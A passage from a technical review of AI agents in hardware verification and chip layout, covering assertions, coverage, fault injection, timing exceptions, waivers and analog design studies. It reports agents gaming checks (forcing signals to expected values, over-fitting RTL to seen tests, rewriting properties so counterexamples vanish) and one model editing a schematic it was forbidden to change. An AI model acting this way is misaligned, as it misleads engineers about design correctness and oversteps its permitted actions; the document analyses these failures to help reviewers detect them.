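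Kong and Abdelwahab withhold the RTL under test from their test generator, so the tests can't copy the RTL's mistakes. The tests and the RTL may still reflect the same misreading of the specification. AgentDV's register checks avoid interpreting the specification, but they depend on the register map being correct. OpenTitan generates the registers' RTL from the same map, so an error in the map would affect both the RTL and the checks.

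### When the agents ask a person

*Hey AI, Generate Me a Hardware Code!* (Gadde, Radhakrishna et al., 2025) describes a workflow at the chipmaker Infineon in which an engineer resolves ambiguities. One agent plans the design and another plans the formal verification, both from the same specification. Other agents write the RTL and the properties, criticise each other's work and run the tools. If they haven't solved a problem after five rounds, it goes to a person.

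The team tried this on five small designs with GPT-4o, now an old model. The agents' 115 properties led to 52 counterexamples and covered 86.21% of the designs on average. Engineers then removed redundant properties, added missing ones and corrected misunderstandings. All the remaining properties passed, and average coverage rose to 97.73%. The engineers spent 30 to 55 minutes on each design, including time spent repairing the RTL.

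That is a modest amount of help for a large improvement, but the five-round limit brings in the engineer only when the RTL and the property keep disagreeing. If both planning agents misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, the RTL satisfies the property at the first attempt and nobody calls the engineer. Gadde and colleagues see the shared specification as an advantage because it keeps the design and its verification from diverging, but it also removes some of the disagreements that would reveal a misreading. Asking both agents to list their assumptions before they start, then comparing the lists, would catch some of these cases.

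### Assertions

An assertion is a property written in code, which a simulator can check during a run or a formal tool can try to prove. A useful one must express the requirement and refer to the right signals in the right clock cycle. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* that an assertion can be valid code and still do neither.

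*AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested assertions that language models wrote from the specifications alone for 83 open-source designs. The researchers kept the assertions that a formal tool could prove on the correct RTL, then ran them on 20 copies of each design, with one bug planted in each copy. GPT-5.2 produced valid code 95% of the time, and its assertions were connected to 62% of the logic, but they caught 10.2% of the bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught the most in a single run, 11.7%, and three merged runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 18.5%.

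Although newer models probably catch more than those older ones, Müller and colleagues found much the same gap when they repeated the method on 23 of the designs with the newer Claude Sonnet 5. The assertions were connected to 99.9% of the logic, but formal coverage, which takes into account what the proofs used, was 15.5%.

This can happen with an arbiter, the circuit that decides which of several units may use a shared resource. An assertion that at most one unit has a grant at any time is connected to all the logic that produces grants, but it also holds for an arbiter that never grants anything.

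Many assertions have a trigger and pass automatically whenever the trigger is absent. If the trigger can never occur, the assertion always passes, which engineers call a vacuous pass. Suppose an agent writes this rule for requests and grants:

```systemverilog
// A request to a free arbiter gets a grant within 4 cycles
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
  (req && !busy) |-> ##[1:4] grant);

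// Can the trigger ever occur?
cover property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
  req && !busy);
```

The part of the assertion before the arrow is the trigger, and the part after it requires a grant one to four cycles later. If the RTL raises `busy` in the same cycle as `req`, the trigger's two conditions are never true at the same time, so the tool proves the assertion even if the grant wire is unconnected.

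In a cover check, the tool searches for a run in which the trigger occurs. Here the tool reports that none exists, so the agent has to choose another trigger, such as `$rose(req)`, which is true in the cycle when the request goes from low to high. Many formal tools add these cover checks automatically, but that helps only if the wrapper passes the result to the agent and the engineer.

Smith and colleagues ran into this problem on a real arbiter. Without tools for experiments, their agent proved three of ten properties, and a fourth passed vacuously. When they let it simulate the design and replay the formal tool's counterexamples, it proved six, including a corrected version of the vacuous one. The result comes from a single attempt on one small design. The agent also sometimes cheated by forcing signals to the expected values instead of driving the design's inputs.

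Showing an agent the RTL as well as the specification can help or hurt its ability to find bugs. When Wu and colleagues did this with RTL containing five bugs, the models caught more of them in some designs but fewer in larger ones, such as the openMSP430 processor, apparently because they took the faulty behaviour as intended. It is probably best to have one agent write assertions from the specification, then have another read the RTL and add more.

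An engineer can't read every assertion closely on a large design. Assertions that cover the interfaces and the most expensive failures deserve a full reading, with attention to the trigger and the cycle in which each signal is compared. For the rest, the engineer can start with the list of triggers that never occurred.

### Coverage closure

Agents are good at finding inputs that reach unexecuted code. On HORIZON's test-generation tasks, average coverage rose from 86.5% to 97.9% over 32 rounds, and several designs went from 20–40% to nearly full coverage. The benchmark's checks determined when the agent could stop, so it had no particular reason to cover the remaining code.

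But coverage counts code that ran, even if nothing checked the result. An agent told only to raise coverage could therefore delete every comparison from the timer's testbench without lowering the score. Synopsys's claim of 20% more coverage doesn't show how many more bugs the tests would find.

AgentDV's results for the contest's AES block show that a perfect pass rate and high branch coverage can hide untested logic. Every test passed and branch coverage was 93.1%, but only 37.0% of the lines ran. To encrypt something, a test has to load a key and some data, start the engine, wait and read the result. AgentDV's tests mostly read and wrote registers, so they didn't exercise most of the encryption logic.

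Coverage also rises when someone removes hard cases from the total. If tests reach 940 of 1,000 coverage points, coverage is 94%. Excluding 50 of the 60 missing points as "unreachable" raises it to 940 of 950, or 98.9%, with no new tests. Some exclusions are legitimate. Gadde and colleagues attribute most of their uncovered code to dead code and default branches that can't run. A formal tool can often prove that code is unreachable, and the team should ask for the proof.

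Missing data can have the same effect by accident. HORIZON's assertion tasks finished with average coverage of 100%, but that average includes only 60 designs because seven others produced no readable coverage report. Yu and colleagues disclose this clearly, but an agent's overnight summary might leave it out.

A person should approve every exclusion and see the reason for it. For the most important features, the engineer should also ask which check would fail if the covered code gave a wrong answer.

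### Debugging and over-solving

Agents can now diagnose failures and repair them. HORIZON had fixed 25.7% of the debugging tasks in its benchmark after one round and all of them after 13. According to the abstract of a 2026 DAC conference talk, *Towards a Fully AI-Native EDA Stack*, agents in production use can find the root cause of a failure and suggest a fix in under 15 minutes, though that figure doesn't measure accuracy.

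Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, checked the accuracy of LLM explanations for eight failed proofs. With a simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right signals every time, but only three of its explanations were fully correct. It tended to report the cycle in which signals first diverged instead of the one in which the assertion failed. A better prompt raised the score to at least six out of eight. So an engineer can start from the agent's list of signals but should check the timing and the cause on the recorded waveform.

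The engineer also needs to know whether the agent repaired the design or the test. A single change that edits both deserves suspicion.

Even an agent that can't edit the tests can fit the design to them. HORIZON's agent, which ran on GPT-5.3, could read the simulator messages, logs and failure traces from every round, and the same checks decided the final score. It eventually completed every benchmark task except one, which was faulty. Yu and colleagues warn that such an agent may be "over-solving", that is, adapting the RTL to the failures and fixed tests it has seen instead of implementing the specification. They don't measure how often this happened.

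Suppose the timer's tests try every stored number from 1 to 1,000, and an agent has to fix negative slack. The agent replaces the 32-bit counter with a 10-bit one, which is faster, and the slack turns positive. Every test still passes because ten bits can count to 1,023, but the timer fails the first time software stores 1,024.

Yu and colleagues recommend giving the agent useful feedback during repair but reserving other checks for the final decision. These could include random tests, a separate reference model, formal equivalence checks or a different simulator set-up. One random test with a large number would expose the 10-bit counter.

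But if the team shows the agent the log of a failed held-back test, the agent can fit the design to that test, and the team needs a new one. If the team tells the agent only that the test failed, an engineer may have to diagnose the failure. Held-back tests can also miss errors. Yu and colleagues cite studies of software benchmarks in which patches passed the held-back tests without behaving as the developers intended.

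An equivalence check has no test cases for an agent to fit its design to, and it works well after a pure optimisation. When the agent has fixed a bug or added a feature, the old and new versions should differ, so the engineer has to specify exactly where.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Fault injection, also called mutation testing, checks whether tests can detect errors. A program makes many copies of the RTL, each with one small fault such as a swapped condition or a changed constant, and runs the tests on every copy. A fault counts as caught if at least one test fails on that copy.

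Krishnamurthy and colleagues test whether an agent's assertions are good enough by planting 20 faults in a design and calculating the share caught, excluding faults that no longer produce meaningful hardware. If the share is below 85%, the language model is given the missed faults and strengthens the assertions. Six of seven designs reached 90 to 100%, four of them in the first round. The seventh, a memory controller, was stuck at 36.8% after four rounds, partly because some faults changed timing settings whose effects didn't show up within the cycles the proof explored.

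So a survivor doesn't always mean a weak test, and someone has to read the survivors to find out. Suppose a team plants 200 valid faults in the timer and the agent's tests catch 184, or 92%. An 85% threshold would accept this result without further work. The engineer reads the other 16 instead:

| Survivors | What the engineer finds | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | The edit doesn't change the behaviour | `count == limit` became `count >= limit`, but the count never exceeds the limit | Remove from the total |
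| 5 | A check is missing | Clearing the interrupt in the cycle when it should rise now suppresses it | Add tests |
| 3 | The tests are too short | The counter has 31 bits instead of 32 | Prove the property formally |
| 1 | The specification has a gap | Writing 0 stops the timer but leaves the old count in place | Ask whether software can read the count |

Excluding the seven harmless edits, the tests caught 184 of 193 faults, or 95.3%. The five missing checks matter more than the percentage, since one of them could have let a lost-interrupt bug reach the finished chip. The agent can sort the edits that the tests missed and propose explanations, but the engineer should ask for a formal proof that an edit is harmless, because excluding edits as harmless is also the easiest way to raise the score.

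Planted faults are a limited check because they are usually small, local edits, while real bugs often involve a missing feature or an interaction between blocks. Running every test on every faulty copy of the design also takes a lot of computing time. *AssertGen* (2025) left out its largest design because the runs would have taken more than 120 hours. If the agent sees all the planted faults, it can write one narrow test for each, so the team should hide some of them.

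Fault injection also can't reveal a misreading that the design and the tests share. If both assume that the timer's interrupt repeats every four cycles when the firmware needs three, the tests will catch every planted fault that changes the four-cycle interval and still miss the original error. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments, the language model read the RTL before it wrote the first assertions, so a high score shows how well the assertions detect changes to the design's current behaviour, but not whether that behaviour meets the specification.

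### What a formal proof leaves to review

Formal proof seems well suited to agents, because a tool checks the design mathematically no matter who wrote it. In Müller and colleagues' workflow, one agent writes the scenarios, a second turns them into RTL and a third turns them into assertions. A formal tool then checks the RTL against the assertions. On the 23 designs from AssertLLM2, this workflow raised formal coverage to 39.5%, from 15.5% with a simpler method, but the tool could prove only 43.1% of the assertions, compared with 67.8% with the simpler method.

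The printed example shows what still needs review. It describes an adder whose result appears one clock cycle after its operands. The assertion waits a cycle and then compares the result with `a + b`, but by then `a` and `b` may have changed, while the RTL has stored the sum of the old values. A formal tool would find a counterexample as soon as the operands changed.

An agent could respond correctly by making the assertion refer to the previous cycle's operands. It could also add an assumption that the operands never change, but then the tool would prove the assertion only for an adder that always adds the same two numbers. The tool would report a proof in both cases, so the engineer has to read the property and its assumptions to see which change the agent made.

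The RTL and the assertion also use the same overflow formula, taken from the same scenario. The formula is correct for addition, but the proof would succeed even if it were wrong.

Smith and colleagues' agent changed a property in a similar situation. The original property allowed the arbiter to grant access only to a unit that was requesting it in the same cycle. After the tool found a counterexample, the agent rewrote the property to refer to requests from the previous cycle, and the tool proved it. The new property matched what the arbiter did. But if the specification had required a grant in the same cycle, the counterexample would have been a real bug, and the agent's change would have hidden it. Agents should therefore be free to propose changes to a property, but a person who has read the specification should approve them.

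The depth of a proof also needs checking. Many tools explore only a fixed number of cycles from reset, between 15 and 500 in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments. An 80-cycle proof of the timer can't show that the interrupt rises correctly after 100 cycles. The report should distinguish these bounded proofs from proofs that cover runs of any length.

Assumptions are often reasonable, because a block doesn't have to handle inputs that its neighbours never send. For the timer, an agent might assume that software never stores a new number while the count is running, which would make the proof easier but exclude the restart behaviour the specification describes. The engineer should ask for a list of all assumptions, each with the sentence that justifies it, and have the simulator check them as assertions when the timer runs with the rest of the chip. If the processor's software breaks an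 assumption, the proof doesn't cover how that chip uses the timer.

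## Handing over physical design: timing constraints, exceptions and waivers

Physical design, the work of turning a netlist into a finished layout, suits agents in one respect, because they can use slack and the number of rule violations to measure at every step how much work remains. But an agent can also improve both figures by changing the files that determine which paths, conditions and shapes the tools check, without changing the circuit.

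### From netlist to layout

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PDAGENT-BENCH*, describe PDAgent, a system that writes Tcl commands for a commercial place-and-route tool, reads the reports and adjusts its commands. It works through these steps:

1. Floorplan: the agent sets the chip's outline and pins, and positions the macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories.
2. Power grid: it adds the metal rings and stripes that carry the supply voltage across the chip. Too little metal lowers the voltage at distant gates and slows them, while too much leaves no room for signal wires.
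3. Placement: the tool finds a position for every gate, and the agent decides how densely to pack them.
4. Clock tree: the tool adds buffers (gates that strengthen a signal) so that the clock reaches all registers at nearly the same time.
5. Routing: the tool wires the gates together on several layers of metal.
6. Timing repair: the agent has the tool enlarge gates, insert buffers or move cells on the paths that miss their deadlines.
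7. Rule repair: the agent moves or reshapes anything that still breaks the factory's geometric rules.

Each step can undo what an earlier one achieved. Open910, a processor with about 755,000 cells, had a worst slack of +0.001 ns before routing and −0.431 ns after it. Repair raised it to +0.008 ns. If a repair doesn't work, the agent may have to return to the floorplan, which can take hours. A closely related system, described in *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), limits its debugging agent to two retries for a syntax error, four for parameter changes and two returns to an earlier stage before it hands the problem to another agent.

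Youngman and colleagues' doubts about language models and geometry may not apply to models that process images of the layout. In Li, Chen and colleagues' macro-placement tests, a small vision model generated five floorplans per design and refined each for up to five rounds. On one processor design, its total negative slack (the total time by which signals miss their deadlines) was about a sixtieth of the best competing program's, though its layouts took up more area.

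### What the tests show

*PDAGENT-BENCH* has 353 tasks. In 133 of them, a model answers questions about physical design, including tool reports and timing paths. In another 210 it writes a script, and the remaining ten are complete layout flows. Of the eleven models tested, GPT-5.5 did best on most of the questions and scripts. It scored 80.4% on basic concepts and 73.3% on finding the cause of a problem, but its first attempts at layout scripts scored only 45.5% for Synopsys tools and 42.2% for Cadence tools.

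In 48 of its 52 failed Cadence answers, GPT-5.5 chose the right commands but got the details wrong, for instance by writing `-report_dir` instead of `-outDir`. A tool normally rejects an option that doesn't exist, so an agent that runs its own script can correct the mistake. A valid option with the wrong value is more dangerous because the tool accepts it.

Both systems use skill packs, which are folders of reference scripts, parameter advice and debugging rules based on experienced engineers' work. With a skill pack, Gemini 3.1 Pro's first-attempt score on one layout tool rose from 18.9% to 80.0%. Searching the tool manuals instead raised it to 60.0%. The 84.4% in *OpenLayout*'s introduction allows five attempts, so it isn't comparable with the 18.9%. On timing analysis, the score stayed at 63.6% with the skill pack. The pack seems to have helped the model with the tool's commands more than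 with judging timing.

The full flows used a 28-nanometre process from the chip manufacturer TSMC and took an average of 53 interactions with the tools.

| Design | Cells | Clock period | Final worst slack | Rule violations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator controller | 176 | 2.5 ns | +0.622 ns | 0 |
| 16-bit multiplier | 342 | 2.6 ns | +0.251 ns | 0 |
| Serial port | 368 | 3.4 ns | −0.090 ns | 0 |
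| TinyRISCV processor | 15,012 | 5.0 ns | +0.021 ns | 0 |
| AES-256 encryption | 15,516 | 3.5 ns | +0.119 ns | 0 |
| Ethernet controller | 35,172 | 10.0 ns | +5.530 ns | 0 |
| Matrix multiplier | 41,198 | 3.4 ns | +0.002 ns | 0 |
| Nvidia accelerator, small | 270,072 | 2.0 ns | +0.002 ns | 19 |
| Open910 processor | 754,981 | 1.5 ns | +0.008 ns | 125 |
| Nvidia accelerator, large | 1,478,865 | 2.5 ns | +0.021 ns | 85 |

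Six of the ten designs ended with no timing or rule violations. Li, Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining problems on larger designs to the complexity of design choices in an advanced process and to PDAgent's lack of more sophisticated methods for late changes and rule repair. But the only design that missed its timing target was the serial port, one of the smallest. Its slack fell from +1.59 ns before routing to −0.445 ns afterward, and repair recovered only part of the loss. The team didn't run LVS on any design or report hold slack separately.

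*OpenLayout* reports the same stage-by-stage results as *PDAGENT-BENCH* for all ten designs, but it lists the model as Gemini 3.1 Pro, while *PDAGENT-BENCH* lists GPT-5 mini. The two tables therefore count as one result, and it's unclear which model produced it.

ChipOmni completed more of the checks, but on a single design. Wang and colleagues report that it took a small system-on-chip, a processor with memory and peripherals, from a written specification to a layout of 224,181 cells without human help after the start. In the final run, seven routing passes cut rule violations from 82,385 to zero. The layout, which has not been manufactured, passed DRC and LVS and met timing at nine corners, which are combinations of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature. The timing target was easy to meet because a 25 MHz clock allows 40 ns per cycle and the slowest path needed only about 16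 ns, leaving a worst setup slack of 23.92 ns.

Commercial tools add further problems. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?*, tested three agent architectures and four models on PicoRV32, a small processor. Skills helped the agents understand individual steps, but the agents still didn't reliably complete the whole flow. Many of the physical design failures came from mismatches between the agents' Tcl commands and the tool's version or mode. Wang and colleagues cite FlowFixer-EDA, a system that uses tool messages to diagnose and repair failed runs, although it works on open-source flows.

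*TicTacBench* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter test of timing repair because agents couldn't gain anything by changing the constraints. In 30 tasks, agents rewrote the RTL of designs that failed setup timing. They could check equivalence and get a timing estimate before layout, but couldn't run the layout itself. The researchers then ran the full layout flow in a clean environment with the original constraints. The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, fixed 16 of the 30 designs. Designs that had passed the earlier estimate often failed after layout, so an agent shouldn't stop work just because a design passes that estimate.

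Repairing design-rule violations is also much harder outside prepared examples. Layout tools fix many violations automatically. On one RISC-V design, Cadence's repair function cut the number from 9,395 to 2,750, leaving the rest for an engineer or an agent. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design*, found that Claude Opus 5 cleared 95.0% of test cases with planted violations but only 54.7% of cases with violations left by real tool runs. Three other models fixed 57% to 63% of the real violations that needed one edit, but only 2% to 18% of those that needed several. The agents were limited to eight actions per repair task, and one model's results on the real cases were still improving when the researchers raised the limit, so longer runs might do better.

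### One line that removes a timing violation

Suppose a signal has one clock cycle of 1.00 ns to travel between two registers. It arrives after 1.12 ns, and the receiving register needs it 0.03 ns before the clock edge. With no skew, the path fails:

slack = 1.00 − 1.12 − 0.03 = −0.15 ns

An agent could use faster gates, move the two registers closer together or divide the calculation between two cycles. It could also add this line to the timing constraints:

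```tcl
set_multicycle_path 2 -setup \
  -from [get_cells a_reg*] -to [get_cells result_reg*]
```

The line declares a multicycle path, which here gives the signal two cycles to arrive:

slack = 2.00 − 1.12 − 0.03 = +0.85 ns

The violation is gone, but no gate or wire has changed. The line isn't suspicious in itself. *SDCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write timing constraints, lists multicycle paths among the standard timing exceptions, and *LATCH* (2026) includes constraint changes among the ordinary ways to meet a target frequency.

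The declaration is right if the receiving register never stores the value at the first clock edge. In a slow multiplier, for example, a control circuit might hold the inputs steady for two cycles and let the result register load only at the end of the second. If the register loads in every cycle, the declaration is wrong and the chip may store a half-finished result. The chip would work at about 870 MHz (a clock period of 1.15 ns), but not at the specified 1 GHz. Ordinary RTL simulation won't reveal the fault because it ignores gate delays. An equivalence check won't either, since the logic hasn't changed.

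A timing report doesn't contain the information needed to decide. The RTL designer knows how the control circuit should behave, and a formal tool can check whether it does:

```systemverilog
// Never load in the first cycle after an input changes
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
  $changed(a) |-> !load);
```

The exception is justified if the tool proves this property for every run, under assumptions that hold on the real chip. Sometimes the delay depends on software, such as a driver that waits before starting the next step. The tool can't prove from the RTL alone that the driver waits, so the firmware team has to confirm it.

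Even a correct declaration can cause trouble if it's incomplete. In the usual constraint format, moving the setup deadline one cycle later also moves the hold check one cycle later. The tool then requires the signal to take longer than 1.00 ns, and an agent may add unnecessary delay buffers to meet that requirement. Engineers normally add a second line to return the hold check to its original cycle.

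### Other ways to get a clean report

A false-path exception removes a path from timing analysis. It is correct when a signal can never affect the result through that path, for instance because the path needs two switches in positions that the control logic never combines. The RTL designer is again the person most likely to know whether this is true. According to *SDCoder*, one earlier system looked for false paths by simulating each design with a functional testbench, but few designs come with one. Even with a testbench, simulation can only show that the tests didn't use the path. Wildcards can also exempt signals by mistake. If an engineer writes an exception for `cfg*` to cover settings that stay fixed while the chip runs, it will also exempt a signal called `cfg_valid` that changes all the time.

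An agent can also drop a corner from the timing analysis. Suppose a path has +0.04 ns of slack under typical conditions and −0.06 ns in a slow chip at low voltage. Without the slow corner, the worst slack in the report would be +0.04 ns. Dropping the corner is right only if the product will never operate under those conditions, which whoever owns the product specification should decide.

Some scripts leave out corners temporarily for good reasons. One *OpenLayout* task calls for commands that check both setup and hold at a single corner before the clock tree exists, because hold repair normally comes later. The corner's name suggests it assumes the highest wire capacitance, which slows signals. Hold violations tend to be worst when signals are fast, so the final report could miss them if nobody restores the other corners.

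A waiver can hide a fault that is still in the layout. Some waivers are reasonable, such as one for an unusual shape that the factory has already accepted inside a purchased memory. But a waiver may cover more than the person who approved it intended. Suppose a rule requires 20 nm between wires, and the factory accepts an 18 nm gap at one spot where both wires carry the same signal. A waiver for those exact shapes is safe, but one for that rule across the whole block would also hide an 18 nm gap between wires carrying different signals, which could short together. Even a waiver limited to one spot becomes dangerous if a later repair moves a different wire there.

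One broad waiver could make the report show zero violations for the small Nvidia accelerator, which still has 19. The report should therefore give the DRC violation count both before and after waivers, and a named person has to approve each waiver.

An outdated constraint file can produce a false pass even if the agent does nothing wrong. Suppose an engineer shortens the clock period from 1.00 to 0.90 ns while the agent is working. A signal that arrives after 0.92 ns and needs 0.03 ns of setup time has +0.05 ns of slack in the agent's report, but −0.05 ns under the new requirement. The specification's owner has to say which version applies. In their survey of handoffs, Liu and colleagues say that when a result invalidates an earlier assumption, the plan needs a new version and the dependent steps need to be rechecked. They also suggest injecting failures to test whether a system notices outdated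 information. A team could do this by giving an agent last month's constraints in a trial run.

### What agents have done and what they could do

There seems to be no published case of an agent hiding a physical-design fault with an unjustified exception, a dropped corner or a waiver, but few tests would have revealed one. Wang, Fang and colleagues fixed the constraints in advance, while Liu, Xu and colleagues let agents edit them. In one prompt, Liu, Xu and colleagues told the agent to "optimize design configuration or timing constraints" to cut a design's effective period from 212.2 to 210.0 picoseconds. Effective period is usually the clock period minus the worst slack, so a wrong exception on the slowest path would lower it. The functional checks in that test simulate the RTL, so they wouldn't detect the exception.

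In *CLOSER-Bench*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) plan for such evasion but don't report any. Their final check rebuilds the design with untouched scripts, adds corners that the agent hasn't seen, and looks for paths without a deadline. Looking for those paths can expose missing constraints, but it would not catch the two-cycle declaration, because that path still has a deadline, just a later one.

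The documented failures are more ordinary. Li, Tang and colleagues found faults in the power grids of all ten designs when agents worked from tool manuals instead of skill packs. The faults included missing rings and stripes not connected to the supply. Such errors are serious but fairly easy to detect.

An agent could clear a spacing violation by deleting a wire, which might satisfy the geometric rules that DRC checks but break the circuit. To see whether this happened, Liu, Xu and colleagues compared the connections and devices before and after 648 successful repairs by three models, and found no changes. A stricter version of the audit flagged 116 other edits as breaking the circuit, all in runs that had already failed DRC. This is good evidence that the successful repairs were genuine, although the audit didn't include Claude Opus 5, the model with the highest repair scores.

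In analog work, Yoshioka saw a model alter a schematic it was forbidden to change. Agents may also alter timing constraints they should leave alone, especially when the prompt invites them to edit the file.

### What to compare before and after a run

The rule for test files can be simple. *GateTruth* (2026), a benchmark for RTL design, treats any change an agent makes to its validation files as a sign of an invalid approach. Constraints need more judgement because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, negative slack may come from an incorrect constraint. The agent should be able to propose a correction, and the reviewer needs to see exactly what changed.

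| Item | What the reviewer compares | What a difference might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | The settings the tool actually applied, as well as the file | A slower clock, a later deadline or a smaller safety margin |
| Exceptions | Every false and multicycle path, with the number of paths it covers | The agent exempted a failing path, or a wildcard now matches more signals |
| Waivers | The rule, the exact shapes and the violation count before waivers | A real violation has disappeared from the total |
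| Corners | The full list, separately for setup and hold | The tool no longer checks the worst conditions |
| Tool and library versions | Version numbers and checksums, including the rule files | The slack changed because the delays or calculations changed |
| Netlist and RTL | A new equivalence check, with a list of anything it skipped | The logic changed, or the check left part of it out |

Checksums matter for tools as well as data, because a modified tool may still display the old version number. *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents* (2026), for example, describes agents that edit the layout software's source code to get better results. If a modified timing tool reports better slack, the reviewer should repeat the analysis with the approved version.

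The most useful check on timing is to analyse the finished layout twice, once with the final constraints and once with the set approved before the run. In the two-cycle example, the slack is +0.85 ns with the final constraints but −0.15 ns with the original ones, so the whole improvement came from the exception. If the agent had shortened the path enough, the slack would be positive with both sets.

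The reviewer also has to read the warnings from the second analysis. Synthesis may have renamed a register since someone wrote the original constraints, and many tools skip a constraint that matches nothing. A skipped exception can make a good path appear to fail, and a skipped clock definition can leave paths with no deadline. If nobody can justify a new exception, the reviewer should remove it and send the path back to the agent for repair.

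## Handing over analog blocks: a study from specification to layout

A digital layout with positive slack and clean DRC and LVS reports will usually work if its RTL and constraints are right. But an analog amplifier can obey every geometric rule (DRC), match its schematic (LVS) and still oscillate, because its behaviour depends on small capacitances that neither check measures. Liu and colleagues likewise write that a clean DRC report shows that a layout is legal but is little evidence of its quality. The circuit also has to pass a simulation with the extracted parasitics, under the right conditions.

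Yoshioka's main experiments tested whether coding agents could get four analog blocks through that simulation as well, on SKY130, SkyWater's open 130-nanometre process.

### What the four circuits do

An analog-to-digital converter measures a voltage and reports it as a binary number. Yoshioka studied one type most closely, the successive-approximation (SAR) converter. It works like a balance scale with a set of weights, each half as heavy as the one before. To measure 0.7 V on a scale from 0 to 1 V, it tries 0.5 V and keeps it, adds 0.25 V and removes it because the total is too high, then adds 0.125 V and keeps it. The result so far is 101 in binary, or 0.625 V, and each further step adds a bit. The weights are capacitors, which designers build from identical small units, using twice as many for each bit as for the bit below it. A comparator makes each decision by detecting which of two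 voltages is higher.

To test a converter, engineers feed in a pure tone and compare its strength in the output with the strength of everything else there. This is the signal-to-noise-and-distortion ratio (SNDR), measured in decibels, and about 6 dB is worth one bit:

effective bits = (SNDR − 1.76) / 6.02

A second kind of converter, the delta-sigma modulator, samples much faster than the signal requires and uses feedback to push most of its error to frequencies that a filter later removes.

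A phase-locked loop (PLL) makes a fast clock from a slow, accurate one. It divides the output of a fast oscillator by a whole number N, compares the result with the slow clock, and adjusts the oscillator until the edges line up. With a 25 MHz slow clock and N = 32, the oscillator settles at 800 MHz. The oscillator's edges still arrive slightly early or late, a variation called jitter.

| Block | Model | What the agent started from | Area | Main result after extraction | Target |
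|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11-bit SAR converter | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Specification and an earlier design | 0.036 mm² | SNDR 63.7 dB | At least 60 dB |
| Delta-sigma modulator | GPT-6 | Specification and a behavioural model | 0.977 mm² | SNDR 96.6 dB | At least 95 dB |
| PLL | GPT-6.1 Sol | Specification | 0.279 mm² | Jitter 9.8 ps | At most 10 ps |
| Microphone amplifier and filter | Gemini 4 Neon | Specification | 0.991 mm² | Input noise 2.35 µV | At most 2.5 µV |

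All four met their targets, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The SAR converter passed with slow, typical and fast transistors, while the other three results are for typical transistors only. Yoshioka reports independent rechecks of the SAR converter and the PLL, but not of the other two. The PLL met its jitter target by only 0.2 picoseconds, and its jitter figure is partly an estimate. The open-source simulator can't calculate jitter directly from device noise, so, as the specification required, the agent combined the simulated noise of each part in a mathematical model. A 3% error in that model would be enough to make the PLL miss its target.

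### Who did what

Yoshioka divided the work among a person, a supervising agent and a design agent for each run. The person set the acceptance criteria and limits such as maximum area, and reviewed milestones that the supervising agent referred to them. The design agent did the engineering, while the supervising agent sent the prompts, audited the logs and verified the results. If a design agent got stuck, the supervising agent could bring in a helper running a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, but had to record this as an intervention.

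Each supervised run had five milestones:

1. A functional model of the block.
2. A schematic that meets the specification with typical transistors and still works with slow and fast ones.
3. A layout that passes DRC and LVS.
4. A simulation that includes the extracted parasitics.
5. A final report, which Yoshioka calls signoff, though no named person has to approve manufacture.

The supervising agent interrupted the design agent at three fixed checkpoints, using the same words in every run. After the third milestone, it told the design agent to inspect an image of the layout and fix what looked wrong. After the fourth, it asked the design agent to explain any loss of performance through experiments that change one thing at a time, then repair the largest causes. Before the final report, it asked it to list anything that could pass DRC and LVS but still make the chip fail, and check each item.

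These texts point the agent towards common problems without stating what is wrong, so a team could reuse them almost unchanged on other analog blocks.

Yoshioka's description of the person as outside the loop is fair for the hour-by-hour work, but a human designer also wrote a layout guideline for the SAR converter, and one of the three converter runs needed four human hints. For the PLL, the supervising agent both wrote the specification and ran the checks, so a mistake about what makes a good PLL could have affected both.

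### One converter from three starting points

Yoshioka had Claude Sonnet 5.5 design the 11-bit SAR converter three times. In the porting run, the agent received an earlier design. In the specification-only run, it started with only the specification. In the models-first run, it also had a set procedure: write functional models of all the blocks, use them to give each block its own specification, and connect the blocks only after each has passed. In all three runs, the agent received the human designer's guideline and area targets when layout began.

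| | Porting | Specification only | Models first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finished schematic | 4.2 h | 5.1 h | 2.2 h |
| Time from start of layout to clean DRC and LVS | 0.9 h | 8.9 h | 11.3 h |
| SNDR of schematic | 65.99 dB | 61.21 dB | 66.79 dB |
| SNDR at first extraction | 57.67 dB | 52.19 dB | 53.87 dB |
| Final SNDR after extraction | 63.71 dB | 59.90 dB | 61.95 dB |
| Final area | 0.036 mm² | 0.100 mm² | 0.055 mm² |
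| Total time | 18.9 h | Missed the deadline | 26.8 h |
| Interventions | None | Four human hints and a helper agent | Helper agent |

The earlier design was a converter in a commercial 65-nanometre process, so Yoshioka couldn't give the agent the original files. A script exported the design as text and removed the confidential process details. The resulting package contained the architecture, a netlist with generic device names and relative transistor sizes, design notes, pictures of the floorplan and the target performance. It had no layout file or process-specific numbers.

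This package made little difference to the schematic. The models-first agent finished its schematic sooner and got slightly better signal quality. The package helped in layout, where the porting agent could copy the old design's arrangement of a capacitor array on each side of a central column. The other two agents had to create their own floorplans and left a lot of space for wiring and protective rings.

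*Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench*, a set of 50 schematic tasks, suggests that stronger models need less help with schematics. The Analog Design Bench Team (2026) gave two models a matching reference circuit for each task, with the device sizes removed. After six hours, this raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate by 18.7 percentage points, but GPT-5.6 Sol's by only 0.7. General written advice on analog design helped little and sometimes did harm. A team preparing material for a strong agent should probably start with floorplans and layout notes from its own past designs, after checking what it may share under the PDK agreement.

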